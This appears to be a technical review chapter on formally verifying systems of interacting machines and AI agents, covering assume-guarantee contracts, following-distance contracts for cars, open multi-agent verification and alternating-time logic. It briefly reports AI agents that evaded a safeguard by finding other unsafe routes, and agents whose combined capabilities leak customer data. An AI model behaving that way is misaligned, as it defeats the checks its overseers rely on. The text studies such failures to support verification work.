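Suppose that different companies own the two corridor robots. Both companies want their robots to get through without colliding. But one robot carries medicine, and the other's owner pays a penalty for late meals, so each company wants its own robot to go first. Verification can establish whether the robots follow a given order of priority, but not which order is right.

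Each owner can set requirements for its own robot, but a rule about which robot goes first binds both owners. They could agree on one, or a body with authority over both could impose it, as ICAO does for aircraft equipment. In the corridor, that body would be the hospital. Nurses and patients have no part in the owners' agreement, so their interests count only if the hospital or the law provides for them. When machines from different industries interact online, there may be no body with authority over both owners, and the laws of the owners' countries may differ.

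Suppose the hospital gives medicine priority. The checkable condition is that whenever a robot with medicine is waiting, no other robot enters until it has passed. Stated this way, it is easier to see than in the plain rule that two medicine robots could block each other, and that a steady stream of them could keep the meals waiting forever. The hospital then has to add a tie-break and a maximum wait. It also needs a way to confirm that a robot that claims to carry medicine really does.

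Legal and social expectations need the same treatment. Leahy and colleagues observe that engineers used to deal with these at the design stage, outside verification. Once a system makes its own decisions, those decisions determine whether it behaves legally or ethically, so engineers must turn the expectations into requirements on its behaviour. For example, "Don't get in the way of staff" might become "no robot delays a member of staff by more than 20 seconds". Somebody has to choose the 20 seconds, decide who counts as staff and say what happens during a fire alarm, and engineers have no special authority to make these choices, although they can test them.

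Some expectations can be expressed as comparisons between traces. A rule against ethnic discrimination could require that two customers who differ only in ethnicity receive the same offer. This has the same form as the confidentiality requirement, with ethnicity in place of the secret. The rule would miss an agent that discriminates by postcode, because two customers with different postcodes differ in more than ethnicity.

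It also matters whether a requirement covers single actions or the whole task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures come from one study. An owner who had required only that unsafe actions be blocked would have seen a 94% success rate.

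## Combining guarantees from separately verified systems

When different companies make the machines, engineers usually have to verify each system separately and combine the results, which works only if each proof's assumptions about the other machines hold. Suppose a tractor's maker has proved that the tractor stays upright as long as no implement brakes it hard, and a baler's maker has proved that the baler never brakes hard as long as the tractor stays below 10 km/h. At 12 km/h, the baler may brake hard and tip the tractor over. Both proofs are correct and both machines meet their specifications, since the tractor's specification includes no speed limit and the baler's covers only speeds below 10 km/h.

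Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* that a component has to meet its specification only while its environment behaves as it should, and that environment includes the other components. Engineers can't drop this condition because, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. But engineers can state the condition precisely and check whether the other components meet it.

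### The basic rule

An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee P. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means, in the definition that *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses, that any system which contains the component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The basic rule combines two such statements:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

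Here "true" stands for no assumption, and ∥ means that the two components run together. So if M₁ guarantees P under assumption A, and M₂ guarantees A unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. This is because every joint run includes a run of M₂, so A holds in it, and M₁ then ensures P.

For the tractor, A is "no hard braking". A baler whose brakes are too weak for hard braking at any speed satisfies A unconditionally, so the tractor stays upright. The baler in the example doesn't satisfy A unconditionally, because its guarantee depends on the tractor's speed. An engineer who tries to apply the rule finds the missing speed limit before the machines reach a field.

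*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule is also complete for programs that exchange messages, meaning that whenever two such programs together satisfy P, some assumption makes the rule work. But the proof uses M₂ itself as the assumption, which doesn't help an engineer who has never seen M₂. When the counterparty is unknown, the useful assumptions are short ones that many different machines can satisfy.

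### When each guarantee depends on the other

The tractor's maker could add a guarantee that the tractor stays below 10 km/h. Suppose, though, that a hard jolt can upset the speed control, so this guarantee holds only if the baler doesn't brake hard. Each machine now relies on the other, and it is tempting to reason as follows:

If ⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P₁ and P₂⟩.

This rule is unsound. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an abstract counterexample. A concrete version has two machines that may do anything, with "neither machine crashes" as the property for both. Both premises hold because each assumes the same property it concludes. The rule would then prove that the two machines never crash, even though their behavior is unconstrained.

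The remedy is to let each guarantee rely only on the past. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used a theorem prover to check a rule of this kind, which has the following premises:

- M₁ satisfies P₁ at each step, provided that P₂ held at every earlier step.
- M₂ satisfies P₂ at each step, provided that P₁ held at every earlier step.

P₁ and P₂ hold at every step, by induction. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both provisos are met automatically and both properties hold. If both properties held at every step before step n, both provisos are met at step n, so both properties hold there too. For the tractor to exceed 10 km/h, the baler must have braked hard earlier, and for the baler to brake hard, the tractor must have been too fast before that. This chain would have to go back to the yard, where the machines were parked and neither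 violation could have occurred.

Rushby's practical example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of control computers. The computers need an agreed list of members to synchronise their clocks, and they need synchronised clocks to agree on the list. Synchronisation in one round depends on the list from the round before, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that, so the dependence is not circular.

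The unrestricted rule also fails for liveness properties. Suppose a buyer's agent waits for the goods and then pays, and a seller's agent waits for the payment and then sends the goods. Each eventually acts if the other does, so both premises of the rule are true. Yet both agents can wait forever. Rushby gives the same counterexample with two programs that each wait for the other to change a variable. Induction can't rule out this outcome, because there is no first step at which an "eventually" property fails.

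A deadline turns each promise into a safety property, such as "the buyer has paid by day 3" and "the seller has sent the goods by day 3". The step-by-step rule now applies, but the two waiting programs no longer satisfy its premises. The seller cannot have missed its deadline by day 2, so the rule requires the buyer to pay by day 3 even if nothing has arrived. The rule is sound because it accepts only agents that will act before the other has delivered. The owners must decide on commercial grounds whether to take that risk.

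Circular reasoning about liveness is possible in some cases. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* extended the induction to promises that depend only on earlier promises. For example, a buyer's agent might promise to eventually pay for each delivery if all earlier deliveries arrived. McMillan demonstrated the method on a processor algorithm that executes instructions out of order. But Rushby notes that the rule is incomplete, so it cannot verify some correct systems.

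### A contract for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a quantitative contract for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every accident by its own behaviour. A car surrounded by others, for example, cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore requires a car only to avoid causing accidents, under reasonable assumptions about what other drivers will do.

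In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane and neither ever reverses. The minimum safe distance between them is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the distance is zero.

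Let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². Then:

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 m

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do if the gap becomes too short. After its response time, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Another induction proves that it never hits the front car. Before a collision can happen, the gap must first become unsafe. The safe distance is defined so that the required response, starting from that moment, prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

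Under the basic rule, the rear car guarantees that it will not hit the car in front, assuming that car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² or reverses. In a queue, the front car can meet this assumption only if it doesn't hit the next car ahead, because a collision would stop it far more abruptly than its brakes could. Each car depends only on those ahead of it, so engineers can apply the basic rule car by car from the head of the queue. If every car keeps to the contract, none hits another from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal theorems for this case and for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, when both have to brake. If both brake at 4 m/s² and the other figures stay the same, they need about 271 m between them.

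Now suppose the front car can brake at 10 m/s². Its braking distance falls from 56.3 to 45 m, and the safe distance rises to about 90 m. A rear car that follows at 79 m, and does no more than its contract requires, would hit the front car at about 34 km/h. The rear car's software has not changed and its proof contains no error, but the proof doesn't apply because it assumes the front car can't brake this hard.

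### Three ways to deal with an unknown counterparty

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. When the other system is unknown, engineers cannot show before release that their assumption about it will hold. They can assume the worst, persuade a whole industry to keep to one contract, or have the machine check each system it meets. The table compares the results for the two cars and estimates how much traffic one lane can carry, assuming each car is 5 metres long.

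| Approach | Assumed braking of the front car | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unlimited | 135 m | about 770 |
| Industry-wide contract | At most 8 m/s² | 79 m | about 1,280 |
| Check finds strong brakes | At most 10 m/s² | 90 m | about 1,130 |
| Check finds weak brakes | At most 6 m/s² | 60 m | about 1,650 |

Assuming the worst case requires no information about the front car's brakes, but it amounts to treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that this prevents a normal flow of traffic. Worst-case assumptions also make verification harder. Bozzelli and Murano (2017), in *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*, studied the problem of checking a system against every environment it could meet, which can take exponential time even for fairly simple temporal logics. Often little can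 be proved under such assumptions, as with the car that has others on all sides.

An industry-wide contract adds almost no overhead while the cars are driving, but people have to negotiate it and make sure that every manufacturer complies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set its values, because these determine what one driver may assume about another. The limit on braking can itself reduce safety, since a car that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to brake more gently when a child runs into the road. A single limit for all vehicles also makes cars leave more room than necessary behind a lorry with weak brakes.

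A check during operation lets a machine set its gap to suit the actual counterparty. The check needs a common format, enough time before the machines come close, and a reason to believe the answer. It also needs a fallback for counterparties that don't answer, which in this example is a gap of 135 m. If another car cuts in, the check starts again.

An industry-wide contract is the easiest of the three options on roads, where regulators already approve vehicles. AI agents that meet online often have no comparable body to set the terms, so their guarantees have to rely on checks during operation and worst-case assumptions about any counterparty that fails them.

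### The cost of verifying composed agents

If both parties do make their programs available, a model checker could in principle search the joint system directly. Dantas and colleagues report that for one AI agent with a finite model, checking a requirement in a standard temporal logic takes time polynomial in the size of the model. For several agents running concurrently, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the total size of their separate descriptions. The memory needed grows only polynomially with that size, but every known general method can take exponential time. Long plans require still more computation.

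This result holds for a fixed requirement and agents with known, finite models. A language model's choices are unpredictable, so the result applies only to a finite model that stands in for it and allows many possible actions.

Requirements about what a group of agents can bring about, whatever the other agents do, are usually written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) shows that checking ATL takes time polynomial in the size of a table that lists the outcome of every combination of moves, and that this table can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has three possible moves, a single state has 59,049 combinations with ten agents and about 3.5 billion with twenty. Dantas and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that, when every agent can see the whole state, the time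 is polynomial in the number of agents. Describing the system more compactly, as a set of modules, doesn't avoid the problem, because checking ATL then takes exponential time, according to *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013).

Dantas and colleagues also report that checking ATL is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, if agents cannot see each other's state and have perfect recall. An agent with perfect recall can base its choices on everything it has ever observed. They regard this as the realistic case for AI agents, which do not observe each other's reasoning, but an AI agent's memory is finite. With a fixed limit on memory and a finite model, a checker could in principle try every strategy, though there would be too many to try in all but very small cases.

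These results are theoretical, and the review found no corresponding measurements for AI agents. It included only two studies that verify systems of several agents. One combines the robots in a factory into a single automaton, and the other places the language model inside a single finite-state machine. Neither treats the agents as separate systems that act at the same time.

Assume-guarantee contracts avoid the joint search because the check doesn't include the counterparty's program. The check can still require a lot of computation. *An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* (2000) shows that verifying one component under an assumption is PSPACE-complete for a restricted temporal logic and can require exponential memory for a richer one. Assumptions therefore also need to be short to keep the check manageable. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between AI agents among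 the open problems.

### Whether the safety of AI agents composes

One agent can read a customer database but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but has no access to the database. Neither can leak customer data alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a minimal example to prove that combining safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe set. The model consists of a list of capabilities and rules stating which combinations produce a further capability. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden one. If u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f, but neither does so alone, then {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe and {u₁, u₂} is not.

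Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The phenomenon doesn't contradict the basic rule, because the database agent is safe only on the assumption that no counterparty will send its data outside, and the email agent has no such guarantee. Combinations of this form are common, at least in benchmarks. Among 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once, although these steps were not necessarily dangerous.

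If the capabilities and rules are known, one can easily check a particular group by combining the agents' capabilities, applying the rules until nothing new appears, and looking for a forbidden capability. Spera also proposes listing all the minimal unsafe combinations in advance. Recognising one takes only polynomial time, because one can test the combination and then test it again with each member removed. Spera mistakenly classifies this problem as coNP-complete, which would make it very hard. Listing them all is difficult because there can be so many. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each, there are more than a million combinations. With unfamiliar agents, the larger problem is that nobody has a full list of their capabilities.

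Guarantees for AI agents are usually probabilities, and the common way to combine them is to multiply, which assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, Mistral Small, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Using one from another vendor made no significant further difference.

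Whether failures are independent matters most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose that a writer and a checker each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the checker would add almost nothing. When every agent in a chain has to succeed, however, multiplying their success rates underestimates the chain's success rate if failures overlap.

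A chain's success rate can be bounded without assuming that its agents fail independently, but the bound is often useless. If ten agents each succeed on 90% of tasks, each could fail on a different tenth, so the guaranteed success rate for the chain is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often agents fail together and then calculating the lowest success rate consistent with the measurements. For one chain of four agents, additional measurements raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%. The method is sound, but it requires running the agents together first, so it can't provide a guarantee for two agents that have never interacted.

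Several groups are adapting contracts to AI agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks on a single agent into three layers. For a care robot, the checks would establish in turn that the plan is permitted, that the robot is certified for its surroundings, and that its movements are safe. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold together with a probability of at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related.

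In an ordinary contract, any violation of the assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantee weakens in proportion to the violation, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which does not yet exist for language models. They call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished work in the field. Their layers check whether a human authorised the request, but not whether messages from other agents are true or well-intentioned.

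*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call an agent makes against assume-guarantee contracts at runtime, and likewise leaves contracts across agents to future work. *VACS* (2026) covers several agents. It gives each agent a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions with approved ones, and builds each shield on the assumption that the other agents respect theirs. This reasoning is circular in the way described above, so it is sound only if each shield relies on what the other agents have already done.

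Experiments also suggest that good behaviour does not carry over from single agents to groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this across 12 business and software tasks. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that safety depends mainly on how the agents are connected, not on how well each agent's behaviour is aligned with what people intend.

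That conclusion is stronger than the experiments support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such studies and notes that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the failures may therefore come from flaws the agents already had. Spera's example avoids this objection because each agent is safe alone by construction, but it proves only that such failures are possible and does not show how often they occur.

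## Systems whose participants are not known in advance

A model checker builds its joint states from a fixed list of participants. It can do this for two delivery robots in a hospital corridor, but not for an open system, where robots arrive, leave and break down while the system runs. Engineers could check the system with two robots, then three, then four, but they would never finish, and each check would be much larger than the last.

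### Checking every size at once

Parameterised verification means checking whether a requirement holds for every number of participants. Engineers describe one participant, called a template, and a system of size n consists of n copies of it, often with a shared controller. No algorithm can do this check for all such systems, but some systems have a cutoff, which is a size such that if the requirement holds for every system up to that size, it also holds for every larger one.

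Suppose that any number of robots use the hospital corridor, all with this program:

| State | What can come next | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| away | cleared | the corridor is empty at that moment |
| cleared | inside | none |
| inside | away | none |

One robot moves at a time, and any robot may stay out of the corridor indefinitely. Two robots must never be in the corridor at the same time. A single robot cannot violate this requirement, but two can if both check the corridor while it is empty, are both cleared, and then both enter. The same violation can occur in a system of fifty robots, because the other 48 can stay away.

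Suppose the engineers merge looking and entering into a single step, and a checker finds no violation with two robots. If fifty robots had a run that ended with two in the corridor, we could delete the other 48 from it. Every remaining step would still be possible, since its only condition is an empty corridor, and removing robots cannot fill the corridor. That would leave a violation with two robots, which the checker has ruled out. The same argument applies to any larger number of robots, so the repaired program is safe for any number, and the cutoff is two.

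The argument works because the robots are identical, none needs another's help to move, and the requirement concerns only two at a time. If the door opened only while another robot held it from outside, a violation in the original program would require three robots, and a check of two would miss it. The argument also doesn't show that every robot eventually makes progress, because deleting robots might remove the traffic that kept one waiting.

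*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) proved that the smallest cutoff is the number of agents the requirement mentions, for a class of systems in which each step involves either one agent or all of them. Extra agents make no difference because they can copy one of the agents already there. The result holds only for requirements that do not refer to the "next" state, because such references could be used to count the agents.

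In one example, robots with unreliable position sensors each move along their own track. One requirement is that a robot that halts knows that every other robot is in its goal region. This requirement refers to two robots, so the cutoff is two. Checking two robots took less than 0.1 seconds, and the result held for any number of robots. An ordinary model checker had not finished building a model of 90 robots after an hour.

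Adding a controller makes cutoffs harder to find. *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2014) gives a condition under which the cutoff is two, or the number of agents mentioned in the requirement if that is larger. Roughly, the controller must always be able to take part in whatever a single agent does next. The paper also shows that some systems have no cutoff. For example, if each robot can pass through a turnstile only once, the requirement "the turnstile turns at most five times" holds for five robots and fails for six. A similar requirement can be written for any number of robots, so no single cutoff works for all such requirements.

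### Participants that join and leave

Parameterised verification allows any number of participants, but that number stays the same throughout a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) let it change during a run in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. In their model, at any moment, the agents present can act, a new agent can join in its starting state, or any agent can leave. Each run involves a finite number of agents, with no upper limit.

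Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the general problem of verifying open systems, which agents can join and leave, is undecidable. Their proof uses agents as the memory of a counter machine, a very simple computer that stores a few whole numbers and can raise, lower and test them. Each number is represented by how many agents are in a particular state. To add 1, the controller acts together with an agent that isn't storing anything yet, or waits for one to join. When an agent that is storing part of a number leaves, that number drops without any instruction, which makes the machine "lossy". Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a lossy counter machine will halt from every starting point. An algorithm that could verify every open system could determine this, so none exists. Each agent has only finitely many states, so the unlimited memory comes entirely from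 the lack of a limit on how many agents can join.

The problem is decidable for a class called collective systems, in which an agent reacts to which actions occur, but not to who performs them or how many agents do. Some robot swarms work this way, but the robots in the corridor don't, because they have to coordinate individually to take turns.

Kouvaros and colleagues check a collective system by turning it into a closed one. They give each agent two extra states, "not yet joined" and "gone", so that the number of copies can stay fixed while agents come and go. Since only finitely many agents join in any run, some closed system is large enough to reproduce that run. Existing methods for closed systems can then give the answer.

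If only one kind of action can happen at a time, as when robots enter a corridor one by one, the problem is still undecidable in general. For these systems they offer a partial procedure:

1. Convert the system to a closed one in the same way, and try the existing methods.
2. If these give no answer, look for a cutoff for the original system without joining and leaving.
3. Check that newcomers fall into step. A newcomer must wait for the next action that all agents take together, and must then be in the same state as an agent that was already there.
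4. If so, the cutoff also holds for the open system, so check every size up to it. If not, give no answer.

Any answer that the procedure gives is correct, but it may give none.

Their tool, MCMAS-OP, implements both methods, and they tested each on one example. In the first example, any number of robots move along a short track, and their sensors may be off by one position. The tool verified that a robot halts only in the target region, that once there it stays for as long as it is in the system, and that every robot always knows that no robot will ever enter the forbidden region. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build.

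In the second example, trains share a tunnel, and a controller keeps a light red while a train is inside. This model had only 45 reachable states. The tool verified that two trains are never in the tunnel together and that the light is red whenever one is there. But it also found that the light, once red, may never turn green again. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that a train can leave the system while it is in the tunnel, so the controller never registers that the tunnel is clear. In the version of the model they present in full, however, a train may also wait in the tunnel forever, which would keep the light red even if no train ever left the system.

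Repairing this by turning the light green some time after a train drops out would be unsafe, because a train that has lost its radio connection may still be standing in the tunnel when the next one enters. The safety requirement would still hold in the model, where a train that has left the system no longer counts as being in the tunnel. With physical machines, engineers therefore have to keep a silent participant in the model as an obstacle until something confirms that it has gone.

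### Other ways to handle changing participants

*Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) limits how many participants are present at once, but not how many take part over a whole run. For example, an endless series of bidders may pass through an auction room with 20 seats. Once a bidder has left, a model can reuse that bidder's name for a newcomer, provided that nothing depends on participants' names.

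Belardinelli and colleagues prove that such a system has a finite model that satisfies exactly the same requirements. If there are never more than 20 individuals present, counting both agents and items of data, and each action mentions at most one of them, then 60 names for each type of agent are enough for a short requirement that names no specific individual. The proof shows only that a finite model exists, and they left open how to construct one in practice, which they called a major challenge.

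Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, check only safety, but need neither a cutoff nor a finite model. They describe a violation with a formula such as "some robot is at the target", which covers any number of robots. They then work backwards from the violation, using a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, to help work out which states could lead there in one step, then in two, and so on. The system is unsafe if this search reaches a starting state, and safe if it runs out of new states without reaching one.

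When agents may skip a step, this search finds every violation, though it may run forever on a safe system. It always finishes if no condition compares one agent's data with another's. When every agent that can act must act, a "safe" verdict is still reliable, but a reported violation may not be real.

In an example from Felli and colleagues, robots attack a position through either of two waypoints, and a cannon defends it. Snow may block some of the paths, and the system counts as safe only if it is safe under every pattern of snow. If the cannon follows a sensible plan, a lone attacker never gets through. If each shot also destroys every robot at the waypoint, no number of attackers can get through. But if a shot is certain to hit only one robot, two that arrive together may succeed, so a test with one attacker would be misleading. When the cannon was allowed to behave in any way, the check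 found a successful attack in 2.7 seconds. The method can include background data such as the snow, but Felli and colleagues left to future work any data that the agents change.

Abd Alrahman and Piterman let agents change their partners instead. In their production-line example, a robot that joins a team tells the other candidates how many more robots the team needs. Once the team is complete, the remaining candidates disconnect from its channel so that they cannot hold up its messages. Checking such a system is PSPACE-complete. It is decidable because the list of agents is fixed. *Reconfigurable Interaction for MAS Modelling* (Abd Alrahman, Perelli and Piterman, 2020) defines a system as a given set of agents that agree on their channels and variables. A robot can stay idle until a team recruits it, but no new robot can arrive. *Language Support for Verifying Reconfigurable Interacting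 Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents R-CHECK, a tool based on this approach.

Recent extensions of parameterised verification often still assume that membership stays fixed during a run. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) describes the number of participants as unbounded but fixed in each instance. *Parameterized Verification of Deterministic MPI Programs* (2026) proves message-passing programs correct for any number of processes without relying on a cutoff. But all the processes must run the same code, and none may accept a message from an arbitrary sender, which a system needs to do when it doesn't know the other participants in advance. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that even verifying systems with any number of communicating processes is out of reach for all but the simplest models.

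### When a newcomer fits no known type

These methods let the number of participants or their partners vary, but they all require engineers to know which programs, or types, the participants may run. Kouvaros and colleagues assume identical agents but note that their results extend to any finite number of types. Belardinelli and colleagues defend a similar assumption by arguing that engineers of auctions and online services know how each type behaves, just not how many copies will run. The assumption is reasonable when one company or industry writes the programs. It is less reasonable for AI agents, because each owner gives an agent different instructions, so there may be almost as many types as agents.

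Suppose a cleaning robot from another manufacturer drives into the hospital corridor without looking. The proof about the delivery robots is still correct, but it no longer shows that the corridor is safe. If the engineers know the cleaner's program, they can add it as a second type and repeat the check. Otherwise, they can add a type that allows anything a newcomer might do. This type doesn't have to describe the newcomer exactly, because a requirement that holds in every run the type allows also holds for any newcomer that stays within it.

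A broad type makes verification difficult because it allows so many behaviours. If a newcomer may enter the corridor at any time, the requirement that two robots are never inside together fails. The engineers can still guarantee that no delivery robot enters an occupied corridor, but the cleaner might enter one.

A door that physically admits only one robot at a time would restore the full guarantee, even for newcomers of unknown type, as long as they cannot force the door. The tunnel example relies on a similar barrier, because a real train can pass a red light unless something stops it. The 2014 version of the model rules this out by making entry a joint step of the train and the controller.

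Engineers can therefore make up for not knowing a newcomer's type by controlling something every newcomer has to pass through. For AI agents, this could be a program that checks each message against the protocol, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes. The check doesn't depend on the type of agent that sent the message, but the program cannot control what agents do outside the channel it checks.

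A participant may also change type while in the system, for example when its owner installs an update. In the model of Kouvaros and colleagues, an agent keeps the same program for as long as it stays. One can represent an update as the old version leaving and a new one joining, if the new version's type is on the list. But the model has newcomers begin in their starting state, which is not where a robot would be if it updated itself halfway along the corridor. The proof therefore covers an update only if the robot installs it while outside the system and somebody has checked that the new version fits a known type. This check involves a single robot, so it is usually much less work than verifying the whole system again.

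Even this smaller check is difficult for a learned system. Dantas and colleagues conclude that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to language models, which are unpredictable and work in ordinary language. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the probability of each step, such as when engineers estimate it from data. This helps if they know which steps an agent can take, but an update to the agent may add new ones.

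Another option is to put the agent behind a filter that allows only the actions its type permits. If the agent cannot bypass the filter, every later version stays within the type, whatever it has learned, so safety properties proved for the type still hold after an update. Progress properties may not hold, because the filter cannot make an agent take a necessary action.

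## Counterparties with goals of their own

Engineers can allow for an unknown newcomer by assuming that it might do anything. But counterparties usually have goals, which their owners gave them, and these make some behaviour much more likely than the rest. Engineers can therefore check a requirement in three ways:

- Does it hold on every possible run?
- Can their own system enforce it, whatever the others do?
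- Does it hold if the others act in their own interest?

The answers can differ even in a very small game.

### Two vehicles at a junction

A self-driving van and a self-driving taxi have stopped on crossing roads at a junction without lights or signs. In each round, both choose at the same moment whether to go or wait.

| State | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| both waiting | both go | crash |
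| both waiting | only the van goes | van across |
| both waiting | only the taxi goes | taxi across |
| both waiting | neither goes | both waiting |
| van across | the taxi goes, or waits | both across, or van across |
| taxi across | the van goes, or waits | both across, or taxi across |
| both across, or crash | none | no change |

The engineers want the vehicles to never crash and both to eventually get across. An ordinary model checker finds that each requirement fails on some runs, since both vehicles may go in the first round and crash, or both may wait forever.

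### What the van can enforce

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL to express strategic ability, meaning what an agent or coalition can bring about whatever the others do. Older logics could express that an outcome was possible if everyone cooperated. For example, engineers verifying the memory of the Gigamax computer had checked that each processor could always get access to a memory cell if all the others helped. In ATL, they could have required that it get access even if the others didn't help.

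An ATL model has a finite set of states, a set of moves for each player in each state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of moves. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move based on everything that has happened so far. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the members of coalition C have strategies that guarantee that every resulting run satisfies ψ.

To find out whether the van can guarantee that it gets across, written ⟨⟨van⟩⟩ F (van is across), a checker works backwards from the goal:

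1. It starts with the states in which the van is across, which are "van across" and "both across".
2. It adds every state from which the van has a move that leads into the set, whatever the taxi does. This adds "taxi across", because the van can then go.
3. It repeats this step until nothing new appears. "Both waiting" never joins the set, because going might cause a crash and waiting might change nothing.

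The game starts in "both waiting", so the van can't guarantee that it gets across. For "always", the checker instead starts with all the states that meet the requirement and removes any from which the van can't be sure of staying in the set. With ⟨⟨van⟩⟩ G ¬crash, it starts with the four states other than "crash" and removes none, because the van can always wait until the taxi is across. So the van can guarantee no crash. The two vehicles together can guarantee that both get across, since one can go while the other waits.

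The taxi can't keep the van out either. If the taxi plans to go at once, the van can wait and follow, and if the taxi plans to wait, the van can go first. But the van must choose before it knows the taxi's plan.

The van can guarantee its own crossing by letting the taxi go first, provided that the taxi never waits for ever. Alur and colleagues call this mild assumption a fairness constraint. But if the taxi's engineers make the same assumption about the van and have the taxi yield, both vehicles wait for ever and both assumptions are false. The same circular reasoning fails for the buyer and seller who each wait for the other to act first.

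Checking an ATL formula without fairness constraints takes time proportional to the formula's length times the number of entries in the table of moves, here ten. A richer version, ATL\*, can combine several statements about time under one coalition, but checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017) describes a model checker for requirements about strategies, time and knowledge.

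### When a vehicle can't see everything

Now suppose that a parked lorry hides the taxi from the van. The van can no longer wait until the taxi is across, because it cannot distinguish "both waiting" from "taxi across". Whenever the van goes, the taxi might go in the same round, so the van can guarantee that there is no crash only by never moving.

Limited information of this kind makes checking ATL undecidable for coalitions with perfect recall. Alur and colleagues credited this result to unpublished work by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, they construct a game with three agents. The third agent's choices split the game into many possible runs, some of which stand for cells of the machine's memory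 tape. The other two agents each see only one signal, so each has to make the same move in certain neighbouring runs that it can't tell apart. This constraint passes information from one cell to the next and forces the pair to act out the machine's computation. The pair can avoid an error for ever exactly if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every machine.

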